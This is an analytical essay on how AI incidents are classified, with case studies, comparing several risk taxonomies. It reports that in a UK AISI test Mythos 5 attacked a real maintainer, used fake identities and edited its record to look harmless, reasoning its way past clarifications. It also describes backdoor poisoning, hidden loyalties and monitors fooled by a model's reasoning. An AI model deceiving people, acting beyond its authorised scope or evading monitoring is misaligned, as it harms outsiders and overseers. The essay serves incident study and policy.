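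The campaign would be misuse whether Claude had done 50% of the work or 99%, because people picked the victims and wanted their secrets. Anthropic treated the case as misuse and banned the accounts. However, the result under SB 53's test of autonomous conduct might depend on whether a ten-minute review is meaningful oversight.

Claude's unrequested actions mostly hindered the spies. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check its results. The case was one of misuse, but from the spies' point of view it also included a malfunction.

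### A safety test that reached a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

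In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

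Nobody at AISI wanted the maintainer harmed, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. But AISI made the conduct possible by deliberately giving the agents internet access, switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and not telling the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake only partly explains the conduct, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

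AISI admits that it did not reconsider internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The incident was not misuse, since no person intended the harm. It was hardly loss of control either, because the model had not escaped and AISI could shut it down as soon as it checked. AISI contrasts the incident with deliberate misuse and describes it as unintended action beyond an agent's authorised scope. The incident would not fit easily into two-part lists like xAI's and NAVER's.

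### Was it an honest mistake?

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI (2026) named alignment failures as a contributing cause. The obvious alternative explanation was that Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. It had called the people it targeted "personas", and a hacking exercise may well include simulated people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, this time with simulated tools so that nobody could be hurt. Models on long tasks work partly from a written summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

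Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications in place. If it had simply been mistaken, the clarifications should have stopped it. When the researchers paused the task and asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

After a section headed DO NOT ATTACK was added, the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about who would get hurt. This suggests that the lack of a prohibition in the original test mattered a good deal, though three failures out of 25 is still a lot for an order that clear.

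Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they tested. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of answers, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, even though the year really was 2026.

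All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. They consider their evidence for that cause indirect because they had no access to Anthropic's training records.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among newer Anthropic models, the rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These two newer models were much more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests of alignment, so the drop could reflect better values or better recognition of tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's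 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's first response concerned the test more than the model. The company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined what the model's conduct revealed about its alignment. Anthropic described the behaviour as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

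Anthropic's account of four similar incidents changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests a partner had built. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

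*Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such incidents, describes how Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. In July, Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools), partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, after examining the models' reasoning more closely, Anthropic concluded that it was biased towards that answer. *Deviant Machines* observes that nobody ever disputed which models had carried out the actions, even as the explanation changed.

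A record that treated the July explanation as final would now be misleading. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, labels the case a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. This is accurate but leaves out the models' biased reasoning.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a better way to record such cases. It divides causes into *system factors*, such as training, *contextual factors*, such as the task and the available tools, and *cognitive errors* in how the agent understands its situation and makes decisions. One incident can have all three. In the AISI case, the system factor would be training that may have rewarded finishing the task by any means, the contextual factors would be open internet access and a faulty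 prompt, and the cognitive error would be the false conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

### Misalignment that somebody caused on purpose

An attacker could also make a model misaligned by tampering with its training data. In laboratory experiments on small models, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In one experiment, a model given the backdoor's trigger produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time after training on poisoned examples alone, but 15.7% of the time after training on a mixture that was one-fifth poisoned.

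If someone planted a backdoor in a company's model, the case would begin as misuse and end as misalignment. One version of this is a hidden loyalty, where a model is trained to secretly serve a particular person or group. The attacker might no longer be involved by the time the model misbehaves, and a customer might trigger the backdoor by accident.

### Banning an account, changing the training or securing the data

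The usual response to misuse is to ban an account, and the usual response to misalignment is to change the model's training. If somebody has sabotaged the model, the developer also has to secure its data. These measures work very differently in the three cases:

| Case | Ban the account | Change the training | Secure the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign | Stops the operators until they open new accounts | Could make the model harder to fool, but might also make it refuse honest security testers | No effect |
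| AISI test | Removes a government tester and leaves the model as it was | Addresses the tendency to attack outsiders | No effect, unless the data caused the tendency |
| Poisoned model | Little effect, since any user might trigger the backdoor | Might remove the backdoor, if the developer finds it | Makes another attack harder |

A developer that classified the AISI case as misuse would respond with an ineffective fix and might think it had solved the problem. If it classified the espionage campaign only as misalignment, it might spend months retraining the model while the campaign continued.

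AISI is restricting internet access during its tests and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. These measures, which are not in the table, are the quickest remedy for the AISI case. They would help whether the underlying cause was a bad instruction, a badly trained model or a saboteur, so an organisation can put them in place before it knows the cause.

The American standards agency NIST takes a similar approach in a proposal on incident response, with one category for attacks on AI systems and another for "misuse or malfunction". The poisoned model would go in the first, and the espionage campaign and the AISI test in the second. This makes sense for an emergency team, which has to limit the damage before anyone knows the cause. Someone still has to separate misuse from malfunction later, to decide between banning a customer and retraining a model.

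### Why the method and the damage are not enough

People already use the method seen in the AISI case. In the XZ Utils affair, discovered in 2024, apparently fake accounts pressured the maintainer of a widely used compression tool to accept more help. A contributor who gained his trust later hid a backdoor in the software. A maintainer who receives a malicious submission and pushy messages cannot tell whether they come from a criminal, a spy or an AI agent trying to finish a test.

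The damage doesn't show why the model attacked, either. If the maintainer in the AISI case had accepted the code, anyone who ran it would have faced the same danger whatever the reason for the attack. The maintainer's caution prevented harm, so the lack of harm isn't evidence of that reason.

### Instructions, logs and training history

The instructions are the best place to start because they can show what somebody asked for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies harms by whether they arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. It counts a system that "worked as designed but was turned to harm" as misuse, and records whether the misuser was the deployer, a user or a third party. Under its coding rules, the espionage campaign would be misuse by a user, but the AISI test would not be misuse because AISI was evaluating the model as a trusted testing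 partner.

But people can lie in their instructions. The spies told Claude they were testing defences, whereas AISI really was running a test. An investigator who read only the prompts might take the spies for honest testers. To tell the two apart, the investigator would also need to know who held the accounts and whether the organisations under attack had agreed to a test.

Activity logs show what the model did beyond its instructions. In the AISI case, they showed that the agent had added the deception itself. But the relevant logs have to be found first. Anthropic's initial search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

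A model's written reasoning is a valuable part of the logs, but it doesn't prove a motive. *Deviant Machines* treats it as the model's possibly false account of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues had little choice but to rely on it, and they list this as a limitation of their study. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Comparing what a model does with what it says when asked, as AISI did, is a better test than examining either alone.

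The training history matters most when sabotage is possible, because a poisoned model and one that became misaligned by accident could receive the same instructions and produce identical logs. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to know what data went into the model and who could have altered it. The investigator would also have to know how the data worked in combination, since Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples did little by themselves.

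Most of these records belong to the developer, which has a stake in the result because a customer is to blame for misuse, while misalignment is at least partly the fault of the developer's training. Outside investigators are therefore important. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees for its investigation of the four incidents, and AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR. Anthropic has announced no comparable review of the espionage campaign, so the public still has only Anthropic's account to support the 80–90% figure.

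## Schemes designed to avoid overlaps and gaps

Even with an incident's instructions, logs and training history, an investigator has to decide how to classify it. If two agencies classify the same kind of incident differently, their figures aren't comparable. Researchers have proposed more systematic schemes, though one group warns that its scheme isn't a set of categories.

### The two conditions

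"Exhaustive" and "exclusive" have exact meanings in the language of sets. Let *S* be the set of all cases, and let *C*₁, *C*₂, … *C*ₙ be the categories:

- The categories are exhaustive if *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ = *S*. Together they contain every case.
- They are exclusive if *C*ᵢ ∩ *C*ⱼ = ∅ whenever *i* ≠ *j*. No two of them share a case.

Mathematicians call a set of categories with no overlaps or gaps a partition. The counts in a partition always add up to the number of cases, but a correct total doesn't prove that the categories form a partition. If an agency puts 10 of its 100 incidents in no category and another 10 in two categories, its counts still add up to 100.

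The easiest way to get a partition is to ask one question and include a remainder, such as "other", among the answers. Crossing two such questions gives another partition. Suppose an agency sorts incidents by four causes and five harms:

- **Causes:** a person intended the harm; an AI system acted against its instructions; many actors interacted and none of them intended the harm; any other cause, or several.
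- **Harms:** to life and health; to property; to political life; to people's control over AI systems; any other harm, or several.

Every incident has exactly one cause and one harm on these lists, so it belongs in exactly one of 4 × 5 = 20 cells. It could belong in two cells only if it had two causes or two harms, and the remainder categories cover any incident that the others don't.

In the election example, a party orders a flood of false messages, which belongs in the cell for intended harm to political life. If an AI system sends the same messages against its instructions, for an aim of its own, only the cause category changes. The agency can total all the harm to political life, or all the intended harm, without counting anything twice.

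This guarantee is worth less than it seems, because an agency that put every incident in the two remainders would also meet both conditions.

### The MIT repository

The largest attempt to separate causes from harms is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) reports that the database holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The same danger can appear many times because each document has its own list.

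Slattery and colleagues found 17,288 records in their searches and screened 7,945 of them, using software that learned from their choices which records to show next. This gave them 43 documents, and experts' recommendations led to another 31. They copied out the risks as the original authors presented them.

To build their categories, they tried to sort a sample of risks into an existing taxonomy, changed it where risks did not fit, and repeated this until the categories worked for all the relevant risks. For causes, they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and for harms, from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models.

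The resulting causal taxonomy has three axes, each with a remainder called "Other":

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

A separate domain taxonomy has seven domains of harm, divided into 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues could sort 1,480 of the risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. Most of the others were too vague or not really risks.

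Four subdomains matter most for the line between misuse and loss of control:

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Human / AI / Other | Intentional / Unintentional / Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 72% / 11% / 17% | 89% / 0% / 11% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 4% | 41% | 69% / 6% / 25% | 35% / 33% / 31% |
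| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 7% | 49% | 8% / 74% / 18% | 52% / 14% / 34% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% | 26% / 24% / 50% | 13% / 39% / 48% |

The first subdomain covers much the same risks as political security in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues. It belongs to a domain named for a cause rather than a harm, "Malicious actors & misuse", which is probably why none of its risks counts as unintentional. Widespread falsehoods that nobody intended would go under misinformation, so anyone listing all the threats to elections would have to search at least two domains.

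"Intentional" also covers risks in which an AI system causes the harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, as in about half of the risks in the third subdomain. Not all intentional risks are therefore misuse. Across the whole database, 35% of risks are intentional, but humans intentionally cause the harm in only roughly 23%.

Slattery and colleagues say that their domain definitions are not mutually exclusive. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits both misinformation and malicious use. Coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk, so each risk still counts only once.

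The repository's categories don't depend on severity. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, reports a survey of 272 experts on how bad each of the 24 kinds of risk could become by 2030. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments add no new safeguards. Such an outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms. Political harm can therefore count as catastrophic here, unlike under California's SB 53. The probabilities shouldn't be added together, because one catastrophe could fall under several headings. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" were among the five risks that the experts considered most severe.

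### Large remainders and mixed causes

"Other" accounts for 20% of the coded risks on entity, 30% on intent and 25% on timing. Adding up the published combinations shows that only about half of the coded risks have a definite category on all three axes.

The large size of the repository's "Other" category matters because it combines risks where both answers apply, risks where neither does, and risks whose authors did not specify an answer. A case in which a model carries out a fraudster's plan and adds a deception of its own could be grouped with a vague sentence about threats to society. Replacing "Other" with "several", "none of these" and "not stated" would still place every risk in exactly one category and would give readers much more information.

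Mixed cases are common in the subjects that are hardest to classify. Half of the risks under loss of human agency are coded "Other" for entity, partly because people hand a decision to an AI system, which then makes it. The causal axes therefore give the least information about the gradual handover of decisions.

### When coders disagree

A partition also doesn't guarantee consistent sorting, because two people may each put the same case in exactly one cell but choose different cells.

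Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into intended and unintended, and agree on 80 of them. If each had labelled a random half of the incidents as intended, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the coders achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

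Correcting for chance matters because 80% agreement can be much less impressive than it sounds. If both coders call 90% of incidents unintended, they would agree on 82% by chance alone.

Slattery and colleagues have not published a kappa score for agreement between coders for either of their taxonomies. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. In a trial of which documents to include, two of them agreed on 21 of 23 records (91%), but the trial did not cover how to classify risks. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. The repository is still a very good map of what people have written about AI risk, but small differences between its percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

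### A decision tree about accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with the accident to be avoided and splits the ways it could happen into branches. If the branches at every split cover all the possibilities, the ends of the tree cover every way the accident could happen.

Critch and Russell start with AI causing harm on the scale of a whole society. They then ask up to five questions about the people who created the technology:

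1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the type is *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is *willful indifference*.
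5. Were they primarily state actors? If not, it is *criminal weaponization*. If they were, it is *state weaponization*.

If each question has a clear answer, every case follows one path to one of the six types. For example, the 2010 stock market "flash crash" falls under diffusion of responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped out over $1 trillion in minutes, although people were able to reverse the damage.

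In one of Critch and Russell's stories, an email assistant slowly makes people distrustful, which they class as "worse than expected." In another, a company's software learns to win customers by creating problems that only the company can solve. Employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and the company continues, which makes it "willful indifference." The email assistant would also become a case of willful indifference if its makers noticed the harm and did nothing, so a case's classification can change over time.

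In a post announcing *TASRA*, Critch hoped the paper would make a good case for "using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks". Critch and Russell are clear that exhaustiveness isn't enough by itself, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but useless.

The first question in Critch and Russell's tree is the most useful, because it lets them include harm from many AI systems with different purposes. Yampolskiy's taxonomy had no place for such harm because he assumed that a system's creators share one intention. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a "production web", a group of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Competition drives companies to automate, much as it drives the haulage firm in the story of gradual disempowerment, until people depend on the web too much to shut it down.

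*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes TASRA as complex. That seems a bit harsh, since classifying a case takes at most five questions. A bigger problem is that all five concern the creators, so users don't affect the classification.

Spies used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. If the attacks had done enough damage to harm a whole society, and if Anthropic counts as the creator, the taxonomy would label the case willful indifference, because Anthropic is a unified group that expected its models to have a major impact, had warned of the risks, and did not intend the harm. That label would apply however hard Anthropic tried to stop the spies. A company that had never considered the danger would get the milder label of "worse than expected", so the taxonomy penalises foresight, which is odd for a taxonomy about accountability.

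The MIT coders found only four of their 24 subdomains in TASRA: weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. They did not find loss of human agency, although TASRA's production web story is about that. They may have coded only the short descriptions of the six types, but a reader who relied on the database would not learn that TASRA covers the subject.

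### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by the kind of remedy they need. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, deals only with harms serious enough to damage humanity significantly, and has four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
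- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

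Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are "not a categorization" and are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which falls under two areas. In such cases they would mostly combine the remedies for both. Anyone who uses the four terms as categories therefore needs to know where they overlap and what they leave out.

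The largest gap concerns a developer who intends the harm. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company builds a model to help overthrow a government, with the company's full support:

- It isn't misuse, because the instructions match the developer's intent.
- It isn't misalignment, because the model does what the developer wants.
- It isn't a mistake, because the developer intended the consequences.
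- It isn't a structural risk, because a change in the chief executive's behaviour would have prevented it.

A developer's plan for its own models understandably omits precautions against the developer itself, since few companies would write these down. The same omission would be serious in a regulator's list, because a developer has the best access to its models and can remove their safeguards. If a rogue executive acted against the company's wishes, the case could count as misuse, but that depends on whose wishes count as the company's.

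One way to close the gap is to define misalignment as a conflict with human values, "irrespective of developer intentions", as Grey and Segerie do in their abstract. The coup model would then be misaligned, since most people don't want their government overthrown. But an obedient propaganda bot would be misaligned too, so this definition overlaps with misuse.

Shah and colleagues' definitions overlap more than their example suggests. Suppose a user asks a model for help with a fraud that the developer has forbidden. If the model knows it is causing harm, the case also meets the definition of misalignment. If the user has tricked the model, as the spies tricked Claude, the case also looks much like a mistake. Most cases of misuse therefore fall into a second area, because misuse depends on what the user intended, while misalignment and mistakes depend on what the system knew.

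Judging what a system "knows" is also hard. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to cover both a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught the model that a harmful action is good. Two coders could easily disagree about what such a model knows.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin avoids having to choose one category by describing each risk on seven dimensions. Besides intent, entity and competency, they are:

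- **Polarity:** whether the harm comes from a single agent or from several.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a simple chain of events, or involves feedback and cascading failures.
- **Reach:** whether it stays with the people involved or spills over to others.
- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of an earlier effect, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

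Entity has three values and the other six dimensions have two each, which gives 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible profiles. Chin uses the seven dimensions to describe six catastrophic risks.

The dimensions work well for loss of control because they clearly distinguish its sudden and gradual versions, so a reader can compare the two without first deciding whether gradual handover counts as loss of control. In the sudden version, one highly capable AI system takes over through a simple chain of events. The gradual version involves many agents interacting in complex ways, with a result that nobody intends.

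Chin also has a leftover category, "variable", which fills 9 of the 42 cells in the summary table. The text describes the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable, but the table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". This is probably a slip, but it shows how easily even one person can classify the same risk in two ways.

None of the seven dimensions records what is harmed. Chin lists surveillance that helps an authoritarian regime among the risks with dimensions similar to those of CBRN weapons, because both involve a person deliberately using a capable system. Grouping them makes some sense for choosing general safeguards, although checking customers' identities won't help much if the customer is the government. But their profiles leave out too much for someone who wants to know what is at stake.

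### Seven scenarios

The table shows how seven scenarios fit the MIT, TASRA and Google DeepMind schemes. In each scenario, the developers are assumed to have foreseen the danger in general terms, as most large AI companies have. "Double" means a scenario fits more than one entry in a scheme, and "gap" means it fits none. The placements are judgements, and another coder might reasonably change several.

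| Scenario | MIT: entity and intent | MIT: subdomain | TASRA | Shah and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police use face recognition at protests | Human, intentional | **Double:** surveillance; privacy | **Double:** willful indifference; state weaponization | **Gap:** the developer intends this use |
| A firm runs a paid bot campaign with a commercial model | Human, intentional | **Double:** disinformation at scale; misinformation | **Double:** willful indifference; criminal weaponization | **Double:** misuse; misalignment or mistake |
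| An assistant sways voters unprompted | AI, other | **Double:** AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Willful indifference | Misalignment, if it "knows" |
| A model deceives its developer | AI, intentional | **Double:** AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | **Gap** until it harms society | Misalignment |
| A model is secretly loyal to an official | Other, intentional | **Double:** power centralisation; attacks on AI systems | **Double:** willful indifference; state weaponization | Misalignment, or a **gap** if the developer planted the loyalty |
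| People gradually hand over decisions to AI | Other, unintentional | Loss of human agency | Diffusion of responsibility | Structural risk |
| A user orders an agent to escape all control | Human, intentional | Dangerous capabilities | **Gap** until it harms society | **Double:** misuse; misalignment |

Gradual handover is the only scenario with a single clear place in all three schemes. This is surprising, since the two-part lists of xAI and NAVER have no place for it. To place it, a scheme needs only a category for harm that nobody in particular intends, and each of these three has one.

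The MIT domains cover all seven scenarios, but five of the scenarios fit two subdomains. Two of these overlaps occur because "dangerous capabilities" describes what a model can do, while "AI pursuing its own goals" describes what it does. Both descriptions include deception and manipulation.

The double entries under TASRA mostly come from uncertainty about who the creator is. A bot campaign has at least two candidates, the company that developed the model and the firm that built the bots with it. Critch and Russell have no rule for choosing between them; with one, the tree would give a single answer. The police case is different because a company that sells face recognition would fall under willful indifference, but Critch and Russell's description of state weaponization mentions law enforcement.

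TASRA's two gaps are deliberate, because Critch and Russell cover only harm to a whole society. But if a model deceived its developer, a regulator would want to know well before any such harm occurred.

In Google DeepMind's scheme, the police case falls outside all four areas because the manufacturer sold the system for this purpose. If the police used a general-purpose model against its developer's terms, the case would be misuse, even though the protesters would face the same surveillance.

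The assistant that sways voters could fall into a smaller gap. If it influenced people over many months without knowing in any sense that this was harmful, it would not be misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition. Its behavior would not quite count as a mistake either, because Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs.

An agent that escapes on a user's orders is the clearest test of the line between misuse and loss of control. The user intends the escape and the agent obeys, so the MIT causal axes describe the case as human and intentional. But none of the three schemes has an entry for cases where a person's order causes everyone, including that person, to lose control. An agency that used the 20 cells could record the case as an intended harm to people's control over AI systems. If the user meant no harm, as with the hobbyist who throws away a password, that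 cell would not quite fit.

### Three remedies

One remedy for overlaps is a rule of precedence. For example, an agency could classify a case as misuse whenever a person intended the harm, whatever else was involved. The rule is quick to apply, and the category counts add up to the number of cases.

The order of TASRA's questions decides which category applies when a harm could fit more than one. TASRA classifies a harmful product with no unified group of creators as diffusion of responsibility, even if some of its creators wanted to hurt people. The MIT coders' instruction to choose the most relevant subdomain serves the same purpose but leaves more room for disagreement.

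A precedence rule files each mixed case only under the category that ranks first, which discards information that may be important later. If an agency files a loyalty planted in a model only as misuse, it might prosecute the saboteur and forget that somebody still has to repair the model. The rule can also distort statistics, because the first category's total includes every mixed case.

Recording an incident only as "misuse" can also hide side effects of safety work. If plotters staged a coup with a very obedient model, the record would not show that the model's obedience had helped them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend good governance in particular against catastrophic misuse of aligned models, along with more robust models and AI control methods, which limit the damage a model can do whatever its goals are. An agency would have to look at misuse and misalignment together to know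 whether such measures worked.

Another solution is to give a case more than one label. Shah and colleagues do roughly this when they combine remedies from more than one area. A loyalty that someone has planted in a model can be labeled both misuse and misalignment, so the people responsible for each will see it.

If an incident can have several labels, adding the totals for each label can count it more than once. Suppose an agency labels 70 incidents as misuse and 50 as misalignment. If 20 have both labels, there are 70 + 50 − 20 = 100 incidents. If the agency doesn't publish the overlap, a reader knows only that there are between 70 and 120. Allowing several labels also doesn't close gaps, since a developer who intends the harm still fits none of Shah and colleagues' four definitions.

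Separate axes avoid both overlaps and gaps, but each added axis requires more information about each case and gives coders another chance to disagree, so a few axes are better than many. If two coders agreed 80% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements were independent across axes, they would agree on both of two axes 64% of the time and on all seven of Chin's dimensions about 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

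Each axis also has to contain only one question. "Cause" usually contains several, which is why mixed causes end up in the remainder. The labels can become axes of their own if the coder has to answer yes, no or unknown to each of these questions:

- Did a person intend the harm?
- Did an AI system act against its instructions?
- Did the interaction of many actors contribute to the harm?

These give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and every case belongs in exactly one. The planted loyalty is yes, yes and no, if the instructions are those of the model's official operators. The AISI test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, is no, unknown and no, because nobody had asked for the attack or clearly forbidden it. Gradual handover is no, no and yes. The coup by a chief executive is yes, no and no, so it no longer falls into a gap. The agency would record what was harmed, and how badly,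 on separate axes.

This remedy seems best for keeping records, and it doesn't rule out the others. An emergency team may still need a rule of precedence to decide whom to call first, and it can use one without deleting the other answers.

Police face recognition would remain difficult to classify. The police would say they intended no harm and the protesters would say the surveillance was the harm, so two careful coders could answer the first question differently. The agency could add "disputed" as a fourth answer and record who disputes it.
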